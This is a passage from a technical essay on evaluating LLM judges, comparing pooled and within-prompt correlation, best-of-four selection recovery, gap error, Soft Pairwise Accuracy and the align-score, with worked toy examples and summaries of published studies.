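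Lenient's correlation was 1 before the scores were converted to verdicts. Its extra 3 points don't affect the correlation of scores, but they put D and E over the threshold.

Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations stop being equal once a third verdict is possible, such as "cannot assess". The middle rank then depends on how common each verdict is, so ranking no longer just relabels the verdicts. The three correlations also differ on a scale of 1 to 5, where reporting more than one can be informative.

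### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A pooled correlation puts the answers to all prompts into one calculation. It mixes two abilities, recognising which prompts tend to get good answers and recognising which answer to a given prompt is best. Two more judges for the running example show how badly the mixture can mislead:

- The first gives every answer to a prompt that prompt's average reference score, which is 5 for P and 3.33 for Q. Its pooled correlation is 0.39, although it has no opinion on which answer is better.
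- The second matches the reference on P but adds 5 points to every answer to Q. It orders every pair within a prompt correctly, and its pooled correlation is 0.44.

Within-prompt correlation distinguishes the two judges. The evaluator subtracts each prompt's average score from the judge's scores for that prompt, does the same for the reference scores, and correlates the results. The second judge then has a correlation of 1. The first judge's correlation is undefined because all its scores become zero after the subtraction.

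The pooled figure is a weighted sum of the two kinds of agreement:

pooled r = √(b₁b₂) × r between prompts + √(w₁w₂) × r within prompts

Here b₁ and w₁ are the shares of the judge's variance that lie between and within prompts, and b₂ and w₂ are the same shares for the reference. When most of the variance lies between prompts, the second term can hardly affect the total.

Landesberg's data are an extreme case. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. The within-prompt term is √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, so the other 0.41 comes from agreement on the prompts' average scores. On these data, a judge that gave every answer its prompt's average reference score would have a pooled correlation of √0.81, or 0.90, but would still choose between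 answers to the same prompt at random.

The Pearson correlation now used as the public LMCA score is also pooled, since it includes positions with only one critique. Part of a judge's score can therefore come from recognizing which positions received good critiques.

### Choosing the best of four answers

Landesberg measured how much a judge with a respectable correlation helps with best-of-n selection. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. Two answers came from a 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. The answers were therefore similar in quality, as they usually are when a system has to choose between them. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. The dataset came with its own score for each answer, which Landesberg used as the reference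 and treats as a proxy for true quality.

The main result is the recovery rate:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

Recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval: 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs, while the reference tied 16.1%. Best-of-n selection needs a single winner, but for nearly every prompt at least two answers shared the top score. When GPT-5 gave different scores to two answers that also differed in the reference, it ordered them correctly 67.6% of the time. Counting its ties as coin flips lowers this to 55.2%.

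Breaking the ties doesn't necessarily make the judge much better at picking the right answer. On 500 of the prompts, Landesberg asked for five scores per answer and averaged them. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but the share of correct picks rose by only 3 percentage points.

Direct comparison did much better when there were only two answers. On 7,000 pairs, choosing by separate scores recovered 21.1% of the possible gain, while direct comparison recovered 61.2%. Direct comparison was much more accurate on large reference gaps than on small ones. The sample included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which are easy for any method, so both recovery figures are slightly inflated.

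The advantage did not hold when the judge had to compare all four answers with one another. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% when it scored answers separately, but only 12.3% from the six comparisons that four answers require. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. Those 40 prompts clearly aren't representative, given that GPT-5's separate scores recovered only 21.0% in the main experiment. Still, both judges did worse with comparisons, which use more than twice as many tokens, so it is worth testing direct comparison on the real task before paying for it.

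#### What raises the correlation without better choices

Easy cases inflate pooled correlation. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answer to the candidates for each prompt, GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. Recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, mostly because GPT-5 avoided the unhelpful answer, which no sensible system would have offered as a candidate. GPT-5 was no better than before at choosing among the four similar answers.

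Recalibration can also raise pooled correlation. Isotonic regression, which rescales a judge's scores without reversing their order, increased it by about 23% on average across five judges and lowered recovery by 0.3 points. When Landesberg also let the correction use answer length, pooled correlation rose by 38% and recovery by 2.6 points, but the judges ordered a smaller share of the untied pairs correctly because length broke many ties, often in favour of the worse answer.

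A pooled correlation is still a reasonable way to compare judges on the same answers. Landesberg ran five on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Pooled correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as their recovery rates, while within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Five judges are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference. The main problem with pooled correlation is that it overstates how useful a judge is, by an amount that depends on the dataset. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain with four answers requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, which fits Claude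 Sonnet 4's result. No such rule is possible for pooled correlation, because it changes with the mix of prompts.

The overstatement should shrink when less of the variance lies between prompts. Landesberg checked this on 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 answers marked right or wrong, where only 30% of the variance in the reference lay between problems. The pooled correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment. The judge was also more useful, with 30% recovery, even though its pooled correlation was lower.

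### Ranking models instead of answers

Leaderboards need another kind of correlation. An evaluator averages each model's scores over many prompts and checks whether the judge ranks the models in the same order as people do. A judge can get this order mostly right even when it is unreliable on individual answers.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 trivia questions. Human graders and 13 automatic judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The paper uses Scott's pi, a statistic related to Cohen's kappa, to measure agreement with the human graders, and reports it on a scale up to 100. The best judges scored in the high 80s. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored only 66, and a simple program that checked whether a listed answer appeared in the response scored 64. Yet their rankings of the nine models had Spearman correlations of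 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking. These correlations matched GPT-4 Turbo's and were higher than those of the two large Llama judges that agreed much better with people on single answers.

The likely reason is that the weaker judges made similar mistakes for every model. A teacher who marks every student down by about the same amount still gets the class ranking right. Errors that favour one model would not cancel out in the ranking, as Swapper's preference for system Y showed.

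The task was also fairly easy because the nine models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Most judges had trouble ordering the weaker models. A good ranking also doesn't make the scores usable. Some judges that agreed with people on over 90% of answers still put a model's total more than 10 points away from its human score.

### Judges of answers about images

The examples so far have compared a judge's ranking with its usefulness for a task. Other studies compare ranking with absolute error, and the two measures sometimes favour different judges.

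Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, tested three vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The models judged 5,717 answers to questions about charts, photographs, web pages and other images. One human annotator had scored each answer from 1 to 5. The last row of this table is a judge that always answers 4, calculated from the published counts of human scores:

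| Judge | Pearson | Mean absolute error | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 1.12 | 70% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.40 | 1.03 | 75% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 0.30 | 1.01 | 76% |
| Always 4 | undefined | 1.03 | 76% |

Gemini has the best correlation and the worst error, and Phi-4 has the reverse. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Gemini is the stronger ranker and Phi-4 the more precise scorer. Phi-4's precision looks much less impressive given the last row. It gave about half of the answers a 4, which was also the most common human score, and this accounts for most of its low error. Gemini gave a 1 or a 5 to about 62% of answers, while the annotators did so for 34%. Its extreme scores were often in the right direction, but they produced large errors when they were wrong.

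All three judges were too generous to weak answers and too harsh on excellent ones. The figures are the average judge score minus the human score:

| Human score | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 |
| 3 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
| 5 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| All answers | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

Phi-4 looks almost unbiased overall, but it gave an average score of nearly 3 to answers that deserved a 1, so a filter based on its scores would let many bad answers through. Any judge that correlates weakly with the reference will shift scores toward the middle of the scale to some extent. But the difference between the judges at the bottom of the scale is real, and Gemini is clearly the safest of the three for catching bad answers, even though it has the largest mean absolute error.

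#### The ranking-scoring gap

Kumar and colleagues also propose a formula for finding tasks where a judge ranks better than it scores. It relies on conformal prediction, a method that uses answers with known human scores to learn how uncertain the judge's scores are. The method then gives each new answer an interval designed to contain the human score a chosen share of the time, here 90%. With w for the average width of the intervals and K for the number of points on the scale,

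ranking-scoring gap = |r| − (1 − w / (K − 1))

The part in brackets is 1 when the intervals have no width and 0 when they cover the whole scale. A positive gap means the correlation is high compared with how informative the intervals are.

For LLaVA-Critic on questions about charts, r was 0.51 and the average width was 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is 0.51 − (1 − 3.08 / 4), or 0.28. The judge's correlation was the highest of its 14 tasks, yet its intervals covered about three-quarters of the scale. On WIT, a task that depends on general knowledge, r was only 0.16 but the width was 2.38, for a gap of −0.24. Charts, infographics and mathematical figures had positive gaps for all three judges. (The published table also gives LLaVA-Critic a gap of +0.195 on a task called MM-Vet, but the formula gives −0.195.)

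The formula gives a gap of 0 both to a perfect judge, with a correlation of 1 and intervals of no width, and to a useless one, with a correlation of 0 and intervals that cover the whole scale. Lenient would also get 0, because conformal prediction uses the human scores to correct for the 3 points it always adds. The gap therefore measures the uncertainty that remains after recalibration, and it can't detect a judge whose raw scores are on the wrong scale.

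Wide intervals are also less surprising at a correlation of 0.5 than the phrase "can rank but cannot score" suggests. When r is 0.5, predicting scores with the best-fitting straight line reduces the typical error by only 13% compared with giving every answer the average score. Halving the error requires an r of 0.87. LLaVA-Critic was mediocre at ranking chart answers as well as imprecise at scoring them. On a separate set of image captions, each rated by several annotators, its correlation was 0.91 and its intervals were only 0.68 wide. The correlations are pooled over different images and questions, so they don't directly show how well it would choose between two answers about one chart.

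### A rubric that sharpens the scores

The wording of a judge's instructions can also affect its ranking and scoring differently. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compares two rubrics for the same judge, Qwen2.5-7B. One is a general rubric written by hand in the style of G-Eval, an early method for grading text with a language model. The other comes from the paper's method, RubricForge, which starts from the handwritten rubric, shows a model cases the judge got wrong, and asks for a better rubric. RubricForge keeps the version whose verdicts most often match the known outcomes on separate validation cases.

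They tested both on 56 runs of WebShop, a simulated shop that rewards an agent from 0 to 1 for how well its purchase matches a request.

| Measure | RubricForge | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.347 | 0.314 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.336 | 0.288 |

Quinn and colleagues explain that the RubricForge rubric leads to more decisive scores, such as 0.2 and 1.0. A purchase that deserves 0.7 but gets 1.0 still ranks above a bad one that gets 0.2, even though its score is off by 0.3. RubricForge's method of selecting rubrics probably encourages this, because it counts only whether the pass/fail verdict was right, so a rubric gains nothing from scoring a partial success accurately.

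G-Eval's scores were closer to the true rewards, and the difference in absolute error is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.083. RubricForge's better ranking could easily be luck. Quinn and colleagues did not test the difference in rank correlation, and it is small for 56 runs. With that many runs, a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6.

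### The same judges on two leaderboards

Cooper and colleagues test this more directly by ranking many of the same judges on both ordering and absolute loss. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the contrast between the two rankings matters here, not the models' positions in them.

| Judge | Weighted ordering error | Place out of 42 | Custom absolute loss | Place out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
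| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 1 | 0.211 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 12 | 0.375 | 24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 29 | 0.312 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 42 | 0.358 | 19 |

Random guessing has an ordering error of 0.173. GPT-5 nano did only slightly better, yet its absolute loss was lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ordered critiques no better than chance but had a lower absolute loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was far better at telling good critiques from bad ones.

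These cases are exceptions. Twenty-eight models appear on both leaderboards, and their ranks have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85. The top ten models are the same on both, in a slightly different order. The choice of metric made little difference among the best judges, but it mattered a great deal among the cheaper models, which people are most likely to use for grading in bulk.

The judges' priors, discussed in the previous section, are a likely cause. A judge that scores every critique too generously has a high absolute loss even if it orders the critiques well.

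The comparison is imperfect because the two leaderboards also use different information. Ordering depends only on the overall rating, while half of the absolute loss comes from detailed ratings such as clarity and correctness. The absolute loss also covers 933 critiques, and the ordering error can't use the many that are the only critique of their position. Gemini 2.5 Flash might therefore have been poor at the detailed ratings instead of too generous overall. Recalibrating its overall scores would help to distinguish these explanations. If it was too generous, the part of its loss that comes from overall ratings should fall sharply. GPT-5 nano would gain much less, since adjusting its scale can't correct how it orders critiques.

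## Whether the judge's gap matches the reference gap

Lenient scores every answer 3 points too high, yet it gets the difference between any two answers exactly right. Ordering metrics don't check the size of that difference, and absolute error puts Lenient last. Gap error measures it directly. For two answers to the same prompt,

gap error = |judge gap − reference gap|

Both gaps keep their signs. Answer A is 1 point better than B in the reference and Swapper scores it 1 point worse, so Swapper's gap error on this pair is 2. These are the gaps for all six pairs in the running example:

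| Pair | Reference | Lenient | Swapper | Compressed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A–C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B–C | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| D–E | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D–F | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| E–F | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mean gap error | | 0 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Constant gives every answer the same score, so its mean gap error is the average reference gap, which is 3 on these answers. This is a useful baseline because a judge with a higher mean gap error would be less informative about gaps than the assumption that all answers are equally good.

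Ordering, absolute error and gap error rank the four judges in three different ways:

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Mean absolute error | Mean gap error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6/6 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Compressed | 6/6 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Swapper | 4/6 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Constant | 3/6 | 1.83 | 3.00 |

Swapper has a lower gap error than Compressed, even though it reverses two pairs and Compressed reverses none. Swapper's gap is off by 2 points on each reversed pair, while Compressed's is off by up to 2.5 points on the pairs that are far apart.

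Real judges also rank differently under different metrics. *RankJudge* had judges either compare two conversations or score each one from 1 to 10, and the two resulting rankings of the judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.81. Part of the difference between the rankings may come from how the judges were questioned rather than from the metric.

The size of a gap matters to a developer deciding whether a model is enough better to justify twice the price. It can also matter in training, where a reward that halves the difference between a good and a bad answer gives a weaker signal. Some training methods rescale the rewards for each prompt, and with those methods Compressed would be as good as Lenient.

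### How gap error relates to the other metrics

Write e for the judge's score minus the reference score. The difference between the two gaps is then

(judge score of i − judge score of j) − (reference score of i − reference score of j) = eᵢ − eⱼ

Gap error is therefore the absolute difference between the judge's errors on the two answers, so any offset the answers share cancels out. As with pairwise accuracy, this holds even if the offset differs between prompts.

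Squaring the gap errors gives an exact link to mean squared error. For a prompt with n answers whose average error is ē,

sum over pairs of (eᵢ − eⱼ)² = n × sum over answers of (eᵢ − ē)²

Dividing both sides by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, shows that the mean squared gap error is twice the sample variance of the errors (the version that divides by n − 1). Swapper's errors on P are −1, +1 and 0, so their sample variance is 1. Its squared gap errors are 4, 1 and 1, which average 2.

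Mean squared gap error depends only on the variance of the errors within each prompt, whereas mean squared error also depends on their average. An evaluator who has the pointwise scores can therefore calculate mean squared gap error without listing any pairs.

Mean gap error also can't exceed twice the mean absolute error when every prompt has the same number of answers, because the difference between two errors is at most the sum of their sizes. Fooled reaches this limit. Its 7-point error on C affects both A–C and B–C, so its mean gap error is 14/6, or 2.33, and its mean absolute error is 7/6. Mean absolute error has no such limit relative to mean gap error, as Lenient shows.

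If the gap error on a pair is smaller than the size of the reference gap, the judge has ordered the pair correctly, because its gap must have the same sign as the reference gap. A larger gap error doesn't necessarily mean the order is wrong. For example, if the reference gap is 1 and the judge's gap is 5, the gap error is 4 but the order is right.

If the judge reverses a pair, its gap error is larger than the reference gap, and if it ties the pair, its gap error equals the reference gap. The weighted pairwise ranking error counts the reference gap for a reversal and half of it for a tie. A judge's mean gap error is therefore never lower than its weighted ranking error on the same pairs.

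Within-tolerance accuracy gives a weaker guarantee. If both scores are within t of the reference, the gap error can be as large as 2t, so the order is certain only when the reference gap exceeds 2t. Swapper's scores are all within 1 point of the reference, which guarantees the order of the four pairs with gaps of 3 or more, but Swapper reverses the other two pairs. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge with perfect adjacent agreement could still reverse two answers that are one point apart and tie two that are two points apart.

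### Correlating the gaps

An evaluator can also correlate the judge gaps with the reference gaps, which removes the penalty for using a different scale. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed such a measure for machine translation, based on score differences between translations of the same passage. If every pair counts in both directions and every prompt has the same number of answers, the Pearson correlation of the gaps equals the within-prompt correlation from the previous section. Lenient and Compressed both have a correlation of 1, and Swapper has 0.91.

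Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found a practical meaning for such a correlation. They wanted to estimate how much better one translation system is than another when people have scored only a few of the outputs and an automatic scorer has scored all of them. Their estimate is

average human gap on the labelled inputs + λ × (average judge gap on the unlabelled inputs − average judge gap on the labelled inputs)

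Each gap compares the two systems' outputs for the same input. The judge's averages on the labelled and unlabelled inputs have the same expected value, so a judge that consistently favours one system doesn't bias the estimate. The judge's scores only correct for chance in which inputs were labelled. If those inputs happen to favour the first system more than the rest do, the bracket is negative and lowers the estimate. The multiplier λ adjusts for the judge's scale.

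When unlabelled inputs are plentiful, this method saves a fraction of about r² of the human labels, where r is the correlation between the human gaps and the judge gaps for those two systems. Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems to get the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means that an evaluator needs about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. Because r is squared, even a judge whose gaps are negatively correlated with the human gaps can save labels.

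Relying on the judge's gaps alone is much riskier. Gao and colleagues used only scores from GEMBA, an LLM-based scorer whose scale matches the human one, to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the differences between systems. The intervals were very narrow, but only about 30% of them contained the true difference. Adding human labels brought the figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human labels alone. These experiments covered only translation, but they suggest that the size of a judge's gaps matters most when there are no human labels to correct it.

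### What "confidence gap" can mean

The judge gap measures how much better the judge rates one answer than the other, which is different from how certain it is of that preference. If two essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, a judge can be certain which is better and still score them almost equally. People also call the judge gap a confidence gap because they assume that a judge that scores two answers 9 and 4 prefers the first more confidently than one that scores them 7 and 6.

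"Confidence gap" can also mean the difference between the strength of a judge's stated preference for an answer and the share of people who prefer that answer. In one of their prompts, Wang and colleagues ask a pairwise judge to call either answer "significantly better" or "slightly better", or to declare a tie. Other judges give a percentage. If a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better and 6 out of 10 raters choose A, the gap is 30 percentage points.

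A vote share measures how many raters prefer a response, not how much better they think it is. All ten raters might choose the essay without the spelling mistake when two essays are otherwise identical, but split 6 to 4 over two very different essays because they value different things. An evaluator should therefore compare the judge's percentages with vote shares, and its score gaps with reference score gaps.

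Converting one into the other requires data. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) fitted a curve that uses the judge's gap to predict how likely the reference is to prefer the first answer. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025, and the reference scores came from GPT-5. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge gap of 0.1 corresponded to a 60% chance that the reference agreed with the judge's preference, and a gap of 0.5 to an 89% chance.

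Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, present CONSTRUCT, a method that scores how likely a model is to have extracted information correctly from a document. The paper uses "Confidence Gap" in a different sense from this section, to mean the average score of the correct outputs minus the average score of the incorrect ones. In one example, a model extracts four fields from an invoice. It gets the vendor and currency right, with scores of 0.99 and 0.98, and the date and amount wrong, with scores of 0.03 and 0.16. The Confidence Gap is 0.985 − 0.095, or 0.89.

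A large Confidence Gap is good, unlike a large gap error. The Confidence Gap needs only right-or-wrong labels, so it can't show whether a judge gets the size of a difference in quality right. Goh and Mueller use it because ranking measures don't account for how far apart the scores are, and a person reading the scores needs low ones to look low. Calibration error is a different measure, which compares a judge's stated confidence with how often it is right.

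### Soft Pairwise Accuracy

People comparing two whole systems usually want to know whether the difference could be due to chance. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, argue that a good automatic scorer should agree with people about this as well as about which system is better. Their metric, Soft Pairwise Accuracy (SPA), compares how strongly the human scores and the judge's scores favour one system over the other.

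Thompson and colleagues measure this with a permutation test. Suppose systems X and Y have answered the same prompts, and X has the higher average score. The test randomly swaps the two systems' scores on some prompts and recalculates the difference between their averages. They repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which X's lead is at least as large as its original lead. A value near 0 is strong evidence that X is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that Y is better, and 0.5 is evidence for neither.

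In the running example, system X wrote A and D, and system Y wrote B and E. X is 1 point better on both prompts. There are four ways to swap the scores, and they give X an average lead of 1, 0, 0 or −1. One of the four reaches the real lead of 1, so the p-value is 0.25. Compressed halves all four leads, so its p-value is also 0.25. Swapper prefers Y on both prompts, so X does at least as well in every shuffle as in the unshuffled scores, and the p-value is 1.

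Over all pairs of systems,

SPA = average of (1 − |human p-value − judge p-value|)

Compressed gets full credit on X and Y, so SPA doesn't measure the size of the gap. The p-value depends on how consistently one system wins and on the number of prompts. If X beat Y by the same amount on each of ten prompts, the p-value would be 1/1,024 whether that amount was 0.1 points or 5.

#### Partial credit for the wrong order

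SPA can give more credit for a wrong order than for a right one:

| Human p-value | Judge p-value | Same order? | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | no | 0 | 0.9 |

In the first row, people clearly prefer one system, but the judge scores the two almost equally. In the second row, people and the judge both rate the systems almost equally, with slight preferences in opposite directions. Pairwise accuracy counts the second row as completely wrong, although a different sample of prompts could easily have reversed either preference.

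This is sensible for choosing a judge whose users will check significance before they act. In the second row, they would conclude from the judge's scores that the systems are about equal, as they would from the human scores. It is less sensible for a developer who will release whichever system scores higher. In the first row, that developer would choose the right system, but SPA still penalizes the judge by 0.4.

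A human p-value of 0.45 can also mean there were too few ratings to detect a real difference. With more ratings it might fall to 0.01, and the judge's credit would then fall from 0.9 to 0.46 if the judge's p-value stayed the same. The human and judge p-values also have to come from the same prompts. A judge that scored ten times as many answers as the humans would usually have more extreme p-values, so having more evidence could lower its SPA. Gao and colleagues describe SPA as a heuristic because p-values measure neither the size of a difference nor the probability that one system is better.

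A judge with a p-value of 0.5 for every pair would have an SPA of at least 0.5, and its SPA would be close to 1 if people couldn't separate the systems either. An SPA of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without this baseline.

#### What SPA gains in practice

Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on automatic scorers of translations. The 2022 English–German contest had 14 systems, which make 91 pairs. Pairwise accuracy gave the 21 scorers only 11 different results, including a five-way tie, while SPA gave each scorer a different result. Under SPA, 163 of the 210 pairs of scorers differed by a statistically significant amount, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy. SPA's rankings of the scorers also changed less when some of the systems were left out. The Workshop on Machine Translation adopted SPA in 2024.

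Finding more differences doesn't prove that they are the right ones, since nobody knows the true ranking of the scorers, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the Pearson correlation between the systems' average scores found more significant differences than SPA on all six datasets. But a single unusually good or bad system affects this correlation more than it affects SPA, which uses p-values and so is limited to differences between 0 and 1.

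Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) applied SPA to LLM judges in *GREEKBARBENCH*. Two Greek lawyers and seven LLM judges graded the same answers from five models to 87 bar exam questions. The judges used either a plain prompt or one in which lawyers had marked the important parts of the correct answer.

| Judge | Plain prompt | With marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
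| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

GPT-4.1-nano's 0.372 is worse than the result of a judge that found every pair of systems indistinguishable. The marked answers helped some judges and hurt others, but five systems make only ten pairs, so one changed comparison can move a result by up to 0.1. The difference between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 in the last column is far too small to matter.

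### A gap 2.8 times too large

In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) directly compared a judge's gap with a person's. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but the result is hard to read because the original names and comments are gone. Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite such code with descriptive names and explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the raw and rewritten versions from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. A person who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs.

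| Overall usefulness | Raw code | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The person's and the judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.77, and both raters preferred the rewritten version in nearly every pair. But the judge's average gap was 2.8 times the person's. Since the average gaps differ by 2.20 points, the mean gap error is at least 2.20, more than half the length of the scale. Most of the difference comes from the raw code, which the judge rated 1.70 points lower than the person did, while it rated the rewritten code half a point higher.

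The judge's gap was also larger on the three more specific qualities, but by less:

| Quality | Human gap | Judge gap | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 0.91 |
| Clarity of names | 2.55 | 3.55 | 0.84 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 0.77 |
| Clarity of structure | 0.60 | 1.35 | 0.37 |

The correlation falls as the human gap shrinks. Each correlation pools 20 raw and 20 rewritten versions, so a judge can get a high correlation just by telling the two groups apart. This is easy for comments, since decompiled code has no useful ones. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore only modest evidence that the judge could rank two rewritten versions correctly.

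It isn't clear that the judge's ratings are the inaccurate ones. The rater was a volunteer with no experience of reverse engineering, and someone who has to work with decompiled code might find the raw version nearly useless too. When the rater scored four of the pairs again, the two sets of ratings differed by 0.94 points on average, close to the average difference of 1.20 between human and judge. Random inconsistency is unlikely to explain why the judge's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs, though, because it would tend to cancel out over that many pairs.

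Asjad recommends checking judges on the size of an effect as well as on ranking. If the human ratings are closer to the truth, studies that use such a judge to measure improvement over raw decompiler output have overstated it, even if the output did improve.

### The align-score

Some evaluators combine ordering and score accuracy in a single number. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) needed to choose a judge for explanations of code in COBOL, an old programming language. Six models each explained the same 25 pieces of code. Seven experts rated the explanations from 1 to 7, but only one expert rated each explanation.

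Their align-score has two parts. The rank disagreement is the average penalty over all pairs of models. A judge that reverses or ties a pair pays a penalty equal to the experts' confidence in that pair. When two models' average ratings are clearly different, the confidence is 1. When they are within about 0.23 points, it depends on a weighted vote of the experts. One pair split 56% to 44%, so its confidence was 0.56 − 0.44, or 0.12. The score error is the mean absolute difference between the judge's average score for each model and the experts' average, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1. Then

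align-score = 1 − [α × rank disagreement + (1 − α) × score error]

where α sets the balance between the two. The published results fit an α of 0.5:

| Judge | Align-score | Rank disagreement | Score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scores with slight changes | 0.866 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 405B | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random scores | 0.589 | 0.475 | 0.347 |

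Maverick ranks the models better, and the 405B model's scores are closer to the experts'. Maverick wins overall only because of the choice of α. Below one third, the order reverses. (The rank figures for these two judges also can't come from the published confidences. With 15 pairs, 0.30 requires a total penalty of 4.5, but the 13 certain pairs cost 1 each and the other two only 0.12 and 0.04.)

A combined score also hides what kind of mistake a judge makes. If scores run from 0 to 10, Lenient would have no rank disagreement and a score error of 0.3, for an align-score of 0.85. A judge with a rank disagreement of 0.2 and a score error of 0.1 would also get 0.85. Subtracting 3 points from each of Lenient's scores would make it perfect, but subtracting a constant from the other judge's scores wouldn't correct their order.

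Neither part of the align-score measures whether the judge's gap between two models matches the reference gap. The confidence weights don't reflect the size of the gap either. Two models with expert averages of 4.52 and 4.20 get a confidence of 1, the same as the best and worst models, which are 0.88 points apart. With 25 ratings per model, the difference of 0.32 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.4 (treating the two sets of ratings as independent), so a confidence of 1 is much too high.

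### Whether reference scores can be subtracted

Using gap error means assuming that a point is worth the same everywhere on the reference scale. But raters might see a trivial difference between a 1 and a 2 and a very large one between a 4 and a 5. If the scores only indicate an order, another set of numbers in the same order would be just as valid but could give different gaps.

Suppose the raters in the running example had used a scale that spreads out the good answers and crowds the bad ones together. Squaring each reference score and dividing by 10 has this effect, so A's score changes from 7 to 4.9, B's from 6 to 3.6 and C's from 2 to 0.4. The judges' scores stay the same.

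| Judge | Gap error, original scores | Gap error, new scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0 | 0.80 |
| Swapper | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| Compressed | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| Constant | 3.00 | 2.30 |

Compressed moves from third place to a tie for first, although the raters still prefer the same answers. Pairwise accuracy and Spearman correlation don't change. The objection is therefore serious, but it applies to more than gap error. The same relabelling changes the weighted ranking error, the absolute error, the Pearson correlation and the average scores on which many leaderboards depend, so someone who rejects subtraction entirely has to give up all of these too.

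Subtracting scores makes more sense for some references than for others. It works well for the number of tests a program passes or the minutes a tool saves, because these are real quantities. It works less well for ratings with a description for each level, and Cooper and colleagues found that equal differences on their scale were not equally meaningful. A single pass mark or set of labels doesn't fix this, because raters still decide how far apart the levels are.

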